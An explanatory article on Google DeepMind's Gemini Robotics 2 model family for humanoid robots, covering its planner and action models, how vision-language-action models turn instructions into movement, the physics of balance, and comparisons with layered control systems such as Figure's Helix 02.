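# Gemini Robotics 2: Google DeepMind's models for whole-body control of humanoid robots

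## What did Google DeepMind release in July 2026?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of three AI models for operating robots, on 30 July 2026. The family extends Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI for text, images, audio and video, to physical work. One model turns instructions into movement, another plans and supervises longer jobs, and a third, smaller motor-control model runs on the robot's own computer without an internet connection.

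The main advance in Google DeepMind's July 2026 release was whole-body control of a humanoid (a robot shaped roughly like a person). DeepMind's earlier models had controlled only the upper body, for work at a table. Carolina Parada (2026), DeepMind's head of robotics, announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a humanoid could now walk, crouch and stretch while handling objects. The release also enabled finer work with hands and grippers, tasks that last several minutes, and cooperation between different types of robots on one job.

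On 10 November 2026, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which replaced the family's main motor-control model.

### One task and the terms it needs

In one of DeepMind's demos, a person asks Apollo 2, a humanoid from the Texas company Apptronik, to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. Its legs, torso, arms and hands all have to work together from a single prompt, although the task sounds trivial, as The Next Web noted in *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Parada conceded that the robot's movement speed still needs work.

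A vision-language-action model, or VLA, produces the movements. It takes camera images and an instruction, as a chatbot can, but outputs movement commands rather than words. These commands are numbers for the robot's control system.

Those numbers depend on the robot's "embodiment", which is its particular body, including its shape, joints, sensors and hands. The hand or gripper at the end of a robot arm is called its end effector. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a robot can move, usually one joint. A door hinge has one degree of freedom, and the five-fingered SharpaWave hand on Apollo 2 has 22. Extra degrees of freedom let a hand close around the can's handle in more ways, but the model has to coordinate more joints at once.

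Lifting the can off the table takes only upper-body control, which means moving a humanoid's arms, hands and torso without using its legs for the task. Putting the can on the bottom shelf takes whole-body control, which means coordinating the legs, torso, arms and hands while keeping balance. Holding the can in an outstretched arm shifts the robot's centre of gravity, and the robot falls over unless the rest of its body compensates.

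DeepMind trained the model for its demo tasks on a mix of teleoperation, video examples and simulation, according to a press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely, either to do the work or to record training examples. If an operator steers Apollo 2 through picking up the can while a computer saves the camera images and joint movements, the recording is one demonstration, an example of a robot doing a task. Training on many demonstrations adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A checkpoint is one saved set of those weights.

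Demonstrations are slow to collect, and a recording from one robot does not automatically suit another with longer arms or fewer fingers. DeepMind's motion transfer technique is meant to reduce this work by letting skills learned on one robot body carry over to another. Researchers measure the result by success rate, the share of attempts at a task that the robot completes.

How well the models handle tasks they weren't trained on is less clear than the publicity suggests. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, advertises a model that can complete a variety of tasks even without training on them. According to a press report on Slashdot, AI models cannot yet do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. Both statements can be true, since "a variety of tasks" doesn't specify how difficult the tasks are. Intricate tasks will probably still require training examples.

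### What each model does

Gemini Robotics 2 is the name of both the family and its main VLA. The VLA controls Apollo 2 from feet to fingertips and also operates two-armed robots without legs.

Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the planner. ER stands for "embodied reasoning". An embodied reasoning model plans physical tasks, tracks their progress and calls other software, but does not move the motors itself. It is a type of vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. DeepMind built ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's general models. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the only output.

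ER 2 produces text, which cannot drive a motor, so it works through tool calls, which are requests to run an outside function such as a navigation program or a VLA. If the instruction is to tidy the whole room, ER 2 might start with the watering can. It would call the VLA with the instruction about the green bin, follow the video until the can is in place, and then make the call for the next object. If the can ends up on the floor, ER 2 can repeat the step. Many humanoids use such a pair of models, one to make the high-level plan and the other to turn it into low-level commands (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots*, 2026).

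The planner does not need DeepMind's own VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can declare whatever VLA or navigation software they have as a tool. It also reports tests in which a person at remote controls carried out the planner's instructions. In another demo, ER 2 called the built-in functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to walk and move its arm to fetch a popcorn snack.

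Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA for robots that cannot depend on a network, either because a remote server would add delay or because their workplace has no reliable connection. DeepMind built it from Gemma, Google's family of smaller models, and from the technology of the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5. According to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model takes in text, images and proprioception (readings of the robot's own position and posture) and outputs robot actions as numbers. Google DeepMind describes its results as competitive with those of larger models on tasks close to its training, but says it is weaker on tasks unlike those in the training data and on robots with many degrees of freedom.

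In the opening of the July post, Parada describes adaptation to entirely new robot bodies "in just a few hours". The detailed part of the post limits this claim to two-armed robots running On-Device 2, which typically need fewer than 200 demonstrations, and the post gives no adaptation time for a whole humanoid. A reader could still conclude that a new humanoid learns to walk about and tidy up in a few hours, because Parada describes a humanoid cleaning up a room two sentences before the claim. According to the model card, DeepMind tested On-Device 2 mainly on two-armed handling of objects from a standing position, and the risks of whole-body control were outside the scope of that testing.

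DeepMind has not resolved the ambiguity since. On its current robotics page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, it promises adaptation to "any bi-arm robot in just a few hours", then mentions "complex humanoid bodies" in the same sentence.

### The robots

DeepMind does not make the robots in its demos. They come from outside companies, and they differ a good deal in build.

| Robot | Body | Hand or gripper | July model in use |
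| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo 2 (Apptronik) | Humanoid with legs | SharpaWave hand or Inspire hand | Gemini Robotics 2 |
| Franka Duo | Two arms, no legs | Robotiq gripper with two parallel fingers | Gemini Robotics 2 |
| Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen platforms | Two-armed set-ups | Varies | On-Device 2 |
| Spot (Boston Dynamics) | Four legs and an arm | Spot's own | ER 2, calling Spot's functions |

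Humanoid Guide reported in *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* that one checkpoint operated Apollo 2 with both kinds of hand and the Franka Duo with its gripper. The same weights had to control both a hand with 22 degrees of freedom and a gripper whose two fingers only open and close. If DeepMind had trained a separate checkpoint for each robot, the demos could have looked identical but would have provided much less evidence about whether one model can control many machines.

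None of the On-Device platforms has legs. The SO101 is a cheap open-source arm popular with hobbyists, Trossen sells arms to research laboratories, and Dexmate makes a two-armed robot on wheels. Apollo 2 and a Franka F3 Duo also appear in DeepMind's demo of two robots cooperating.

Parada thanks Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots as partners. Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots had been working with Google's robotics models since at least 2025, when *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* listed them among the early testers, along with Agility Robotics and Enchanted Tools.

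### From March 2025 to November 2026

Gemini Robotics models have divided the work between a VLA and a planner from the start. *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) introduced the first Gemini Robotics, built on Gemini 2.0, on 12 March 2025. The VLA added physical action to Gemini's outputs, according to Google's Japanese announcement, *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*. A companion model, Gemini Robotics-ER, let robotics researchers use Gemini's spatial reasoning with their own programs.

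The first On-Device model followed on 24 June 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) released it to a select group of trusted testers. Gemini Robotics 1.5 came on 25 September 2025, again as a VLA and a planner. Its main advance was that the VLA could, according to Google DeepMind (2025), transfer motions learned on one robot to another without the model being specialised for each. The planner, ER 1.5, was the first Gemini Robotics model that developers in general could try, through a preview Google announced in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*.

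On 14 April 2026, DeepMind updated only the planner. The new version, ER 1.6, had better spatial reasoning and could combine several camera views, as SiliconANGLE reported in *DeepMind launches Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to meet precise physical AI demands* (2026). In July, DeepMind released new versions of all three kinds of model on the same day.

DeepMind followed the July model with Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as DeepMind's most capable VLA. Like the July model, it runs on Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo, but it finishes tasks 20% to 30% faster, according to *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (Dotson, 2026). DeepMind has also tried it with an ER model on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

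### Who can use the models

In July, Google made the planner, ER 2, available to anyone with a developer account. Developers can use it through the Gemini API, Google's programming interface for outside software, or Google AI Studio, a website for trying out its models. Businesses on Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform got a private preview. Google released the two VLAs, Gemini Robotics 2 and On-Device 2, only to early-access partners.

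Developers can choose between two versions of ER 2, which Google describes in *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*. The standard version can call tools, write code, and run it. The streaming version takes live audio and video, which suits a robot in motion, and it can call tools but cannot run code. Google DeepMind forbids the use of its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transportation.

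Access has hardly changed since July. Google still labels ER 2 a preview, and its developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*, lists ER 2 as the latest planner. Companies that want ER 2 on the enterprise platform must still ask their Google Cloud account team, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, lists that model's status as "Trusted testers".

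Gemini Robotics 2.5 is no easier to get than the VLA it replaced. Only Google's robotics partners have it, and Google has not said whether or when it will open the model to the public, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix News) reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Everyone else can join a waitlist. Outside researchers can therefore test ER 2's planning and video understanding today, but they need an invitation from DeepMind to check the whole-body control that made the July release newsworthy.

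## How does the model turn an instruction into movement?

A vision-language-action model works in a loop. It takes in the latest camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, and outputs a short sequence of motor commands. While the robot carries out that sequence, the model prepares the next one from newer images.

DeepMind's fullest account of such a model is *Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), the technical paper on the first VLA in the family. DeepMind has said far less about the design of the July 2026 model, but it probably works similarly.

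### From camera image to joint command

Suppose a person asks Apollo 2 to put the watering can in the green bin. Camera images show where the can is, the text gives the task, and the joint readings give the arm's current position. Without those readings, the model would have to work out the arm's position from the images, which may not show the elbow.

In the first Gemini Robotics, these inputs formed a single prompt that ended in a question, such as what action the robot should take to close the laptop. A pretrained vision-language model encodes the prompt. It splits the text into word fragments and each image into small patches, and represents every fragment and patch as a list of numbers. It then revises each list many times, using information from the others. By the end, the numbers for the patch that shows the can's handle also reflect the request to move the can.

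A chatbot that answers questions about a photograph works in much the same way up to this point. A VLA adds an action decoder, which turns these numbers into movement commands.

A command might consist of a target angle for each joint and a target width for the gripper. The VLA outputs several commands at once, in a sequence called an action chunk. One chunk might bring Apollo's hand up to the can, and the next might start to close the fingers. The commands may pass through separate low-level controllers before reaching the motors. Google DeepMind recommends these controllers for On-Device 2, the smaller July VLA, to avoid collisions, keep balance and regulate force.

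### Why the commands come in batches

A model large enough to understand open-ended instructions is slow, and it may not fit on the computer inside a robot. In 2025, DeepMind therefore split the VLA in two. The larger part, the backbone, ran in the cloud, and the action decoder was small enough to run on the robot. The backbone was a distilled version of the first Gemini Robotics-ER, meaning a smaller model trained to reproduce the larger one's outputs. According to *Gemini Robotics*, the team optimised the backbone to respond in under 160 milliseconds, down from seconds.

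The full process, from camera image to action chunk, took about 250 milliseconds. If each request starts only after the previous one finishes, the robot gets a new chunk four times a second. Each chunk held many commands, so the robot still moved at an effective rate of 50 commands a second.

The two figures set a minimum length for the queue. At 50 commands a second, each command lasts 20 milliseconds, so a 250-millisecond wait uses up 12.5 commands. The robot therefore needs at least 13 commands in its queue when it sends a new image. With only 12, it would stall for the last 10 milliseconds of each wait, four times a second. A slower network requires a longer queue, with 20 commands for a wait of 400 milliseconds and 100 for a wait of two seconds.

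With a long queue, the robot acts on an old image. If someone knocks the watering can sideways, Apollo's hand keeps moving towards the place where the can used to be. At half a metre a second, the hand covers 12.5 centimetres in 250 milliseconds. The delay approaches half a second if the can moves just after the camera takes a picture and the next picture has to wait to be processed. DeepMind's researchers say the decoder on the robot compensates for the backbone's delay, and they describe the resulting movement as smooth and reactive. That is plausible for the table-top work they tested, but a fast-moving object would be a harder test.

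### Learning by imitation

The first Gemini Robotics model learned its movements mainly from teleoperation. Over 12 months, DeepMind collected thousands of hours of demonstrations of thousands of tasks on a fleet of two-armed ALOHA 2 research robots.

One recording provides many training examples. A 30-second demonstration at 50 commands a second contains 1,500 moments. For each moment, the training software gives the model the images, the instruction and the joint readings, but holds back what the operator did next. The model predicts the next commands, and the software compares them with the operator's. It then adjusts the weights to make the difference smaller. In the simplest form of imitation learning, the quantity to minimise is a sum of squared errors:

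L = Σ (predicted command − operator's command)²

The sum runs over every joint and every command in the chunk. If the operator raised the elbow by 10 degrees and the model predicted 7, that joint adds 9 to the total.

This simple version fails when operators do the same job in different ways. If half of them reach around a mug from the left and half from the right, the prediction with the smallest average error goes down the middle, into the mug. Some newer methods, such as diffusion policies, avoid this. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into one plausible movement, so it can produce a reach from the left or the right. DeepMind used a diffusion policy as a comparison model in its tests.

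Imitation's second weakness is drift. A small error can move the arm to a position that no operator recorded, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. The model can correct its course using the new images it receives every quarter of a second, but only if the demonstrations include a similar position.

With this training, the first Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of the 20 tasks that the team picked from the training set. Pretraining on the web helps the model handle objects that appear in none of the recordings.

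### What web pretraining adds

Even thousands of hours of robot recordings show only a small share of the objects in an ordinary house, while text and images from the web show far more. A model that has learned from the web what a toothpaste tube looks like can find one without a robot demonstration, then use a grasping movement it learned on other objects. DeepMind also kept web documents, code, images, audio and video in the training data when it trained the VLA on robot data.

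*Gemini Robotics* reports several tests of this idea. In one, the researchers gave the robot 25 instructions across five scenes, some of which contained unfamiliar objects. One instruction was to place the toothpaste in the bottom compartment of a caddy. They compared their VLA with the diffusion policy and with their own retrained version of π0, an open-weights VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The π0 version reached for familiar objects correctly but struggled with descriptions such as "blue clip" and failed on tasks with unseen objects. Gemini Robotics did better than both in the difficult scenes.

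A larger test of 85 tasks used a progress score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Gemini Robotics scored 0.88 under familiar conditions and 0.75 against a new background. With instructions in a new language, such as Spanish, it scored 0.68, while the two comparison models scored 0.04 and 0.12. The language result is the most informative, because a robot cannot learn Spanish from demonstrations of arm movements.

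These results do not isolate the effect of web pretraining, because the π0 version also contained a pretrained vision-language model. All three models trained on the same robot data, so the comparison suggests that a stronger backbone works better than a weaker one. Gemini Robotics also ran mostly in the cloud, while each rival ran on a workstation with a single Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. DeepMind's researchers "speculate" that the larger backbone and the diverse training data explain the gap.

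Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating knowledge from skill. The first Gemini Robotics-ER, which outputs text, controlled a real ALOHA 2 robot in two ways. Without demonstrations, it wrote code that called simple functions, such as moving a gripper to a point or closing it. With ten demonstrations in its prompt, it instead followed the examples and listed the positions and angles the grippers should pass through.

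| Condition | Average success | Folding a dress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No demonstrations, model writes code | 25% | 0% |
| Ten demonstrations in the prompt, model lists gripper positions | 65% | 56% |

The model could identify the dress without help, but its grasps were not precise enough to fold it. It did much better with ten examples, although the switch from code to gripper positions may explain part of the gain. The sample was also small, with nine or ten attempts at each task.

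Broad robot training also helps the model learn difficult jobs. The team fine-tuned the VLA on six, including folding an origami fox and packing a lunch box, with 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations for each. The fine-tuned versions averaged 79% success. When the team skipped the general robot training and used only the demonstrations for each job, the model completed none of the six.

Web knowledge seems to help most with recognising things and understanding requests, and less with movement itself. The second-generation VLA's scores fit this pattern: Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* product page reports progress scores of 0.81 when the scene looks different, 0.76 when the wording changes, and 0.54 when the robot has to adapt its movements. Each score comes from a different set of tasks, so the gap may partly reflect how hard each set was.

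### Writing out a step before moving

Gemini Robotics 1.5 added what DeepMind calls thinking. The VLA first writes a short piece of text about what to do next, adds it to its own input, and then produces the movement commands.

If the instruction is to sort clothes by colour, the text might be a note to move the gripper left, closer to the clothes. According to the Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the model first breaks the instruction into segments that take a few seconds each, such as picking up a rain jacket. It can then break a segment into basic motions, such as closing the gripper.

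The researchers say this helps because it replaces one hard translation with two easier ones. Going directly from "sort the clothes" to joint angles is difficult because the same instruction calls for different movements at every stage of the job. Working out the next small step from the instruction is a language and vision problem, which the backbone handles well. Turning "close the gripper" into motor commands is a much narrower problem, and the demonstrations contain many examples of it.

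DeepMind had tried an earlier form of this in the March 2025 paper. The researchers fine-tuned a version of the first VLA to predict the path of each arm over the next second before it produced commands. They then tested it on unfamiliar tasks that required some reasoning:

| Task | Standard VLA | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort a toy mouse into the matching pile | 29% | 79% |
| Find the sushi and put it in the lunch box | 45% | 73% |
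| Pack the smallest soda can | 30% | 40% |

The gains are large on the first two tasks, but the written-out paths may not account for all of the improvement, because the reasoning version also received extra training on relabelled robot data.

For Gemini Robotics 1.5, the researchers made a cleaner comparison by measuring the VLA's progress on multi-step tasks with its thinking mode on and off. They alternated the two versions on the same robot so that a change in lighting or a worn gripper would affect both. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a "sizable improvement" in the progress score with thinking on.

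A higher progress score does not necessarily mean the robot finished more jobs. In one of the paper's other tests, a robot that picked up a cube but failed to put it in a bag earned 0.3 out of 1. Thinking could raise the average by getting the robot further into jobs it still failed to complete.

The researchers also describe two benefits that they observed but did not measure. A person can read the text to see what the robot is about to do, and the robot can recover from mistakes. In one run, Apollo was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The next line of text was about picking up the bottle with the left hand. Nobody had to program that response, and the VLA did not need separate software to detect the failure. But one example doesn't show how often the text matches the movement, and an operator would need to know that before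 relying on the text.

Thinking also takes time. If writing a line of text added 250 milliseconds to the delay in the earlier example, the robot would need 25 queued commands instead of 13. Thinking is also limited as a planning method. On eight longer jobs, some of which required a web search, the thinking VLA on its own reached a progress score of 44% at best. DeepMind gives such jobs to the separate ER planner.

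### What is known about Gemini Robotics 2

DeepMind appears not to have published a model card or technical report for the main Gemini Robotics 2 VLA, which controls the humanoid. Searches in December 2026 found neither. The other two July models have cards that name the models they build on. Public information about the VLA comes from the launch post and product page, which describe what it does but explain little about how it works.

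| Design question | DeepMind's description of Gemini Robotics 2 | Best guess from earlier models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Vision and language | Camera images, text and joint readings |
| Output | Motor control for the whole body | Chunks of numerical commands |
| Base model | Undisclosed | A recent Gemini model |
| Where it runs | Undisclosed | Mostly in the cloud, with a small decoder on the robot |
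| Delay and command rate | Undisclosed | No firm basis for a guess |
| Training data | Undisclosed | Demonstrations from several robots, plus web text, images and video |
| Written reasoning | It lets robots "reason through every movement" | Short written steps, as in Gemini Robotics 1.5 |

The output format is one of the safer guesses. All the earlier VLAs produced numerical actions, and so does On-Device 2, which Google DeepMind built partly from Gemini Robotics 1.5 technology. The larger model, released on the same day, probably still uses at least some of that technology, though DeepMind may have changed a good deal to add control of the legs.

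The evidence that the main VLA runs in the cloud is indirect. Parada presents On-Device 2 as the model for robots that cannot rely on a network, which suggests that the main VLA needs one. The 250-millisecond figure may not apply to the new model, because DeepMind measured it on a model from March 2025, and both the models and the hardware have changed since.

It is less clear whether the VLA reasons in writing. Google DeepMind advertises that Gemini Robotics 2 can explain its approach while it carries out an action, but the product page uses that name for both the VLA and the combined system. The explanation could come from a VLA that writes out its steps or from the planner, which already talks to people.

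The 1.5 paper named videos of people and synthetic videos as important next sources of training data, and said the 1.5 design could already learn from video without a record of the motor commands. It also described plans to explore reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, because the robots' dexterity had not improved since the previous generation. The training mix reported on Slashdot included video examples, which is consistent with the plan to use more video. Whether Gemini Robotics 2 was trained with reinforcement learning is unknown.

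The missing delay figure matters more for a humanoid than for a pair of arms fixed to a table. A fixed arm stops if its next command is late, usually without harm, but a humanoid that starts to tip over while carrying a watering can may not have a quarter of a second to wait. A faster controller on the robot presumably handles its balance.

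## What does whole-body control add to upper-body control?

Whole-body control lets a humanoid work on things it can't reach from where it stands, but it also has to keep its balance, unlike a pair of arms fixed to a table. DeepMind moved from upper-body control in Gemini Robotics 1.5 to whole-body control in Gemini Robotics 2.

### Apollo at the table

DeepMind tested the 1.5 model on Apollo, the predecessor of Apollo 2, with 24 short tasks, none of which required walking. The tasks included putting a Rubik's cube into a white bag, moving an egg from its box to a tray, and picking up a particular traffic cone with the right hand. Eight of the tasks came with instructions in Spanish or with many typing errors. Another eight called for adjusted movements, such as picking up a flashlight instead of the cube.

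*Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that on Apollo the model beat DeepMind's older On-Device model in all four types of test, which varied the scene, the wording, the movement and the whole task. The researchers warn that the comparison was uneven, because the older model had trained on less data and needed a separate checkpoint for each robot. They left out the original March 2025 model, whose Apollo version could do little beyond variations of the tasks in its training. The main scores gave partial credit, such as half a point for putting the wrong object in the bag.

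Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, reported that Apollo could also do some tasks shown only to the ALOHA 2 arms during training. DeepMind measured this with seven tasks, including pushing a door aside and closing a drawer. Apollo had few demonstrations of its own, and it gained more from the other robots' recordings than the table-top arms did. Those recordings could help Apollo's arms, but they contained nothing about walking or staying upright because the other robots had no legs.

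The 1.5 model moved more than Apollo's arms and hands. In one run, its written steps included turning the body and looking up or down, and the robot handled objects on surfaces at heights missing from its training data. The researchers use the phrase "whole-body control" when they explain why a humanoid is difficult. They probably meant the arms, hands, torso and head together, since Parada presented control of the legs as new in July 2026.

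### Why legs make the problem harder

The Gemini Robotics 1.5 report gives three reasons why Apollo was harder to control than ALOHA or a pair of Franka arms. Apollo has more joints to coordinate, it has fingers, and its cameras often have a poor view of the work, so it has to move to see. Legs add more joints, often six on each side. They also make the view less predictable, because the head rises, sinks and sways with the body.

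The base of a fixed arm doesn't move, but a humanoid's hand is at the end of a chain of joints that starts at the floor, and an error anywhere in the chain moves the hand. If the robot leans forward at the ankles by one degree more than intended, a hand 1.2 metres above the floor ends up about 2 centimetres too far forward, which could be enough to miss the handle of a watering can.

A humanoid's feet can push down on the floor but cannot pull on it, so nothing holds the heels down when the robot tips forward. An arm bolted to a table can pull on a stuck drawer as hard as its motors allow, but a humanoid that pulls too hard may pull itself over.

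A robot that controls its whole body can also reach the same object in many ways. To get something off a low shelf, it could bend at the waist, squat, kneel or step closer first. Each option strains the motors differently and gives the cameras a different view. If the training demonstrations mix these options, a model that averages between a squat and a step may do neither properly.

Whole-body control also makes demonstrations harder to record. A pair of table-top arms can stop whenever the operator does, but a standing humanoid needs software to keep it upright during the pause. A team therefore usually has to solve part of the balance problem before it can collect much whole-body data.

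Hansen and Xu acknowledge that a wheeled rover does very well indoors but suggest that a humanoid may do better on uneven ground. Parada argues that the world is built for human movement, with tight and cluttered spaces where a robot has to reach, bend and balance. Legs have an obvious advantage on stairs. But a robot with wheels, two arms and a torso that slides up and down could probably have moved DeepMind's watering can across a flat floor with much less risk of falling. The demo is therefore better evidence that DeepMind can control legs than that a robot needs them.

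### Keeping the weight over the feet

An object's centre of mass is the average position of all its mass. For a person or humanoid standing straight with arms down, it lies roughly at the height of the hips. The support area is the patch of floor inside a string pulled tight around both feet, including the gap between them.

A robot that stands still stays up as long as its centre of mass is above the support area. Anything it picks up becomes part of the total. Suppose a 70 kg robot has its centre of mass directly above its ankles and then holds a 3 kg object 0.6 metres in front of them. The combined centre of mass moves forward to

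x = (70 × 0 + 3 × 0.6) / (70 + 3) ≈ 0.025 m

or about 2.5 centimetres. If the feet extend 15 centimetres in front of the ankles, the robot has plenty of room left. Its own body matters more than the load, as these illustrative figures for the same robot show:

| Change in posture or load | Forward shift |
| --- | --- |
| Holds a 3 kg object 0.6 m in front of the ankles | 2.5 cm |
| Stretches out a 4 kg arm, moving the arm's own centre 0.3 m forward | 1.7 cm |
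| Does both at once | 4.1 cm |
| Bends the upper body forward by 45 degrees, with the hips in place | 10.6 cm |

The last row assumes that the upper body makes up half the robot's weight and that its centre is 0.3 metres above the hips. Under these assumptions, bending with empty hands uses about 70% of the available 15 centimetres.

People keep their balance as they bend forward by moving their hips back, without noticing. Someone standing with their heels against a wall can't do that, and will usually tip forward when they try to touch their toes. In the example, the robot has to move its hips back about 14 centimetres to bring its centre of mass back over its ankles. A model that controls only the arms and torso can't make this movement, because it comes from the legs.

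Walking shrinks the support area to one foot whenever the other is in the air, and that foot may be only 10 centimetres wide. A 3 kg object held 0.4 metres out to one side shifts the centre of mass sideways by 1.6 centimetres, about a third of the distance from the middle of the foot to its edge.

Timing matters as much as position. Engineers often approximate a standing robot as an upside-down pendulum, with all its mass at one height:

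a = (g / h) × (x − p)

Here a is the forward acceleration of the centre of mass, x is its position, h is its height above the floor, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and p is the point under the feet where the floor's push effectively acts. The robot moves p forward by pressing harder with its toes. When p is directly below the centre of mass, the robot can stand still. To push itself back from a forward lean, it has to move p ahead of its centre of mass. Since p can't leave the support area, a robot leaning beyond its toes has to take a step, grab something or quickly swing its body.

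The equation also shows how quickly a small error grows. Suppose the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, and the robot takes hold of the 3 kg object but keeps pressing on the floor at the old point. The error grows from 2.5 centimetres to 3.4 after a quarter of a second and almost 7 after half a second. After a full second the formula gives 34 centimetres, by which time the robot is falling.

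In this example, the robot could stay upright through one 250-millisecond delay like that of the first Gemini Robotics model, but perhaps not through two or three in a row. A shove would leave less time to react than a 3 kg load would. Some part of the system therefore has to correct the robot's balance more often than once every 250 milliseconds.

### One network or a layered system

In a single-network design, one model takes in the images, the instruction and the joint readings, and commands every joint from ankles to fingers. The design is appealing because one network can learn to coordinate them. For example, it can learn to lean when reaching for a distant can, and to move the hips back as it leans. Engineers don't have to decide in advance what information an arm controller should send to a leg controller.

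But this model needs a large network to recognise a green bin from a spoken or written request, and it also has to run fast enough to make the many small corrections a second that balance requires. Balance is also hard to learn by imitation, because recordings of successful runs show few near-falls, and the drift that makes a fixed arm miss its target can make a humanoid fall.

A layered design splits control between a slow model and a small, fast controller. The slow model interprets the scene and sets targets, such as a walking direction, a torso height or hand positions. The controller reads the joint angles, the tilt of the body and sometimes the forces under the feet, then commands the motors to meet those targets while keeping the robot from falling. If new targets arrive late, the controller can use the most recent ones to keep the robot standing.

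Engineers used to write such controllers by hand from equations like the one above. Many now train them in simulation with reinforcement learning. The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Software runs thousands of copies of a virtual robot and gives each one random targets to follow.
2. The network earns points for staying close to the targets and loses points for falling, jerky movement or wasted effort.
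3. After each round, the training software adjusts the network's weights to make the better-scoring movements more likely.
4. Throughout, the software varies the floor's friction, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors, and it gives the robot random shoves.

The variations help because no simulation matches a real robot exactly. A controller that works on many slightly inaccurate virtual bodies is more likely to work on the real one. Simulated falls also don't damage a robot, which is important when a skill takes millions of attempts to learn.

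The weak point of a layered design is the connection between its layers. If the slow model can send the fast controller only a walking speed and two hand positions, it can't make the robot brace a knee against a cupboard, even when that is the best way to reach the back. The fast controller usually has no visual input, so it may take a quick step to recover the robot's balance and move the hand away from a can just as the fingers close.

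### Helix 02 and two research systems

The first Helix model from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoids, controlled only the upper body when it came out in February 2025. Figure moved to whole-body control with Helix 02, announced in January 2026, about six months before DeepMind did the same. The announcement described a layered design in some detail.

Helix 02 has three layers. A slow model interprets the scene and the instruction. A faster model turns camera images, touch readings and joint positions into targets for every joint, 200 times a second. The bottom layer, a small network, keeps the robot balanced and commands the motors 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this network on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and in simulation, and used it to replace more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code.

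This arrangement combines features of the two designs. The middle layer sets targets for the whole body, so it can coordinate a reach with a lean, much as a single network would, but it leaves split-second corrections to a separate controller in the bottom layer. That controller can send 1,000 commands a second, or about 250 in the time the first Gemini Robotics took to process one image.

Figure's main evidence was a video in which its robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher, walking around a kitchen for about four minutes without human help. This takes longer than moving a watering can and requires repeated bending. But a video of a successful run doesn't show how often the robot fails, so it can't establish whether Helix 02 is more reliable than DeepMind's model.

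Academic work shows more clearly how much the connection between layers matters. In *LeVERB*, Xue, Huang, Niu and colleagues (2025) objected that most VLAs send their controllers a short, hand-picked set of quantities, such as hand positions and walking speed. They instead let the upper model learn its own compact code for movements, and used reinforcement learning to train a whole-body controller to act on that code. On their benchmark of more than 150 tasks, the system succeeded 58.5% of the time overall, 7.8 times the rate of a simpler layered system, and 80% of the time on simple navigation.

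The ratio is so large mostly because the plainer system did badly, at only 7.5% (58.5% divided by 7.8). But both systems had two layers, so adding a fast controller was not enough, and much of the difference came from what passed between the layers.

*WholeBodyVLA* (Jiang, Chen, Bu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on walking that gets a robot into position to use its hands. Many walking controllers learn to match a requested speed, but a robot about to pick something up needs to stop in the right place, facing the right way, without wobbling. The team trained a controller specifically to advance, turn and squat steadily, and trained the higher-level model partly on first-person videos that contained no robot commands. On the AgiBot X2 humanoid, the system outperformed earlier methods by 21.3%.

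DeepMind has not said whether Gemini Robotics 2 is a single network or a VLA that sends targets to a balance controller. Parada writes that the VLA can control full humanoids "from feet to fingertips", and Google DeepMind describes the model as translating intent into whole-body control "to reach, bend, and balance". Both descriptions fit either design. The page for its November successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, is slightly more specific. Parada credits that model with dynamically balancing the robot's centre of gravity, so that the robot can step, squat and bend instead of reaching from a fixed position, but doesn't specify which software does the balancing.

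A layered design seems more likely than a single network. The earlier Gemini Robotics models were too slow to handle balance on their own, and each of the disclosed systems described above uses a separate fast controller. A single network that handled everything would be a more surprising technical result than anything in the launch post, so DeepMind would probably have mentioned it.

### The watering can, step by step

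The watering-can demo combines most of these difficulties in one short task. Apollo 2 has to work out the walking, grasping and bending from a single instruction. The table shows what the body must do at each stage.

| Stage | Arms and hands | Legs and torso |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk to the table | Stay clear of the furniture | Stop at a distance from which the hand can reach |
| Pick up the can | Find the handle and close around it | Lean in, then take the extra weight |
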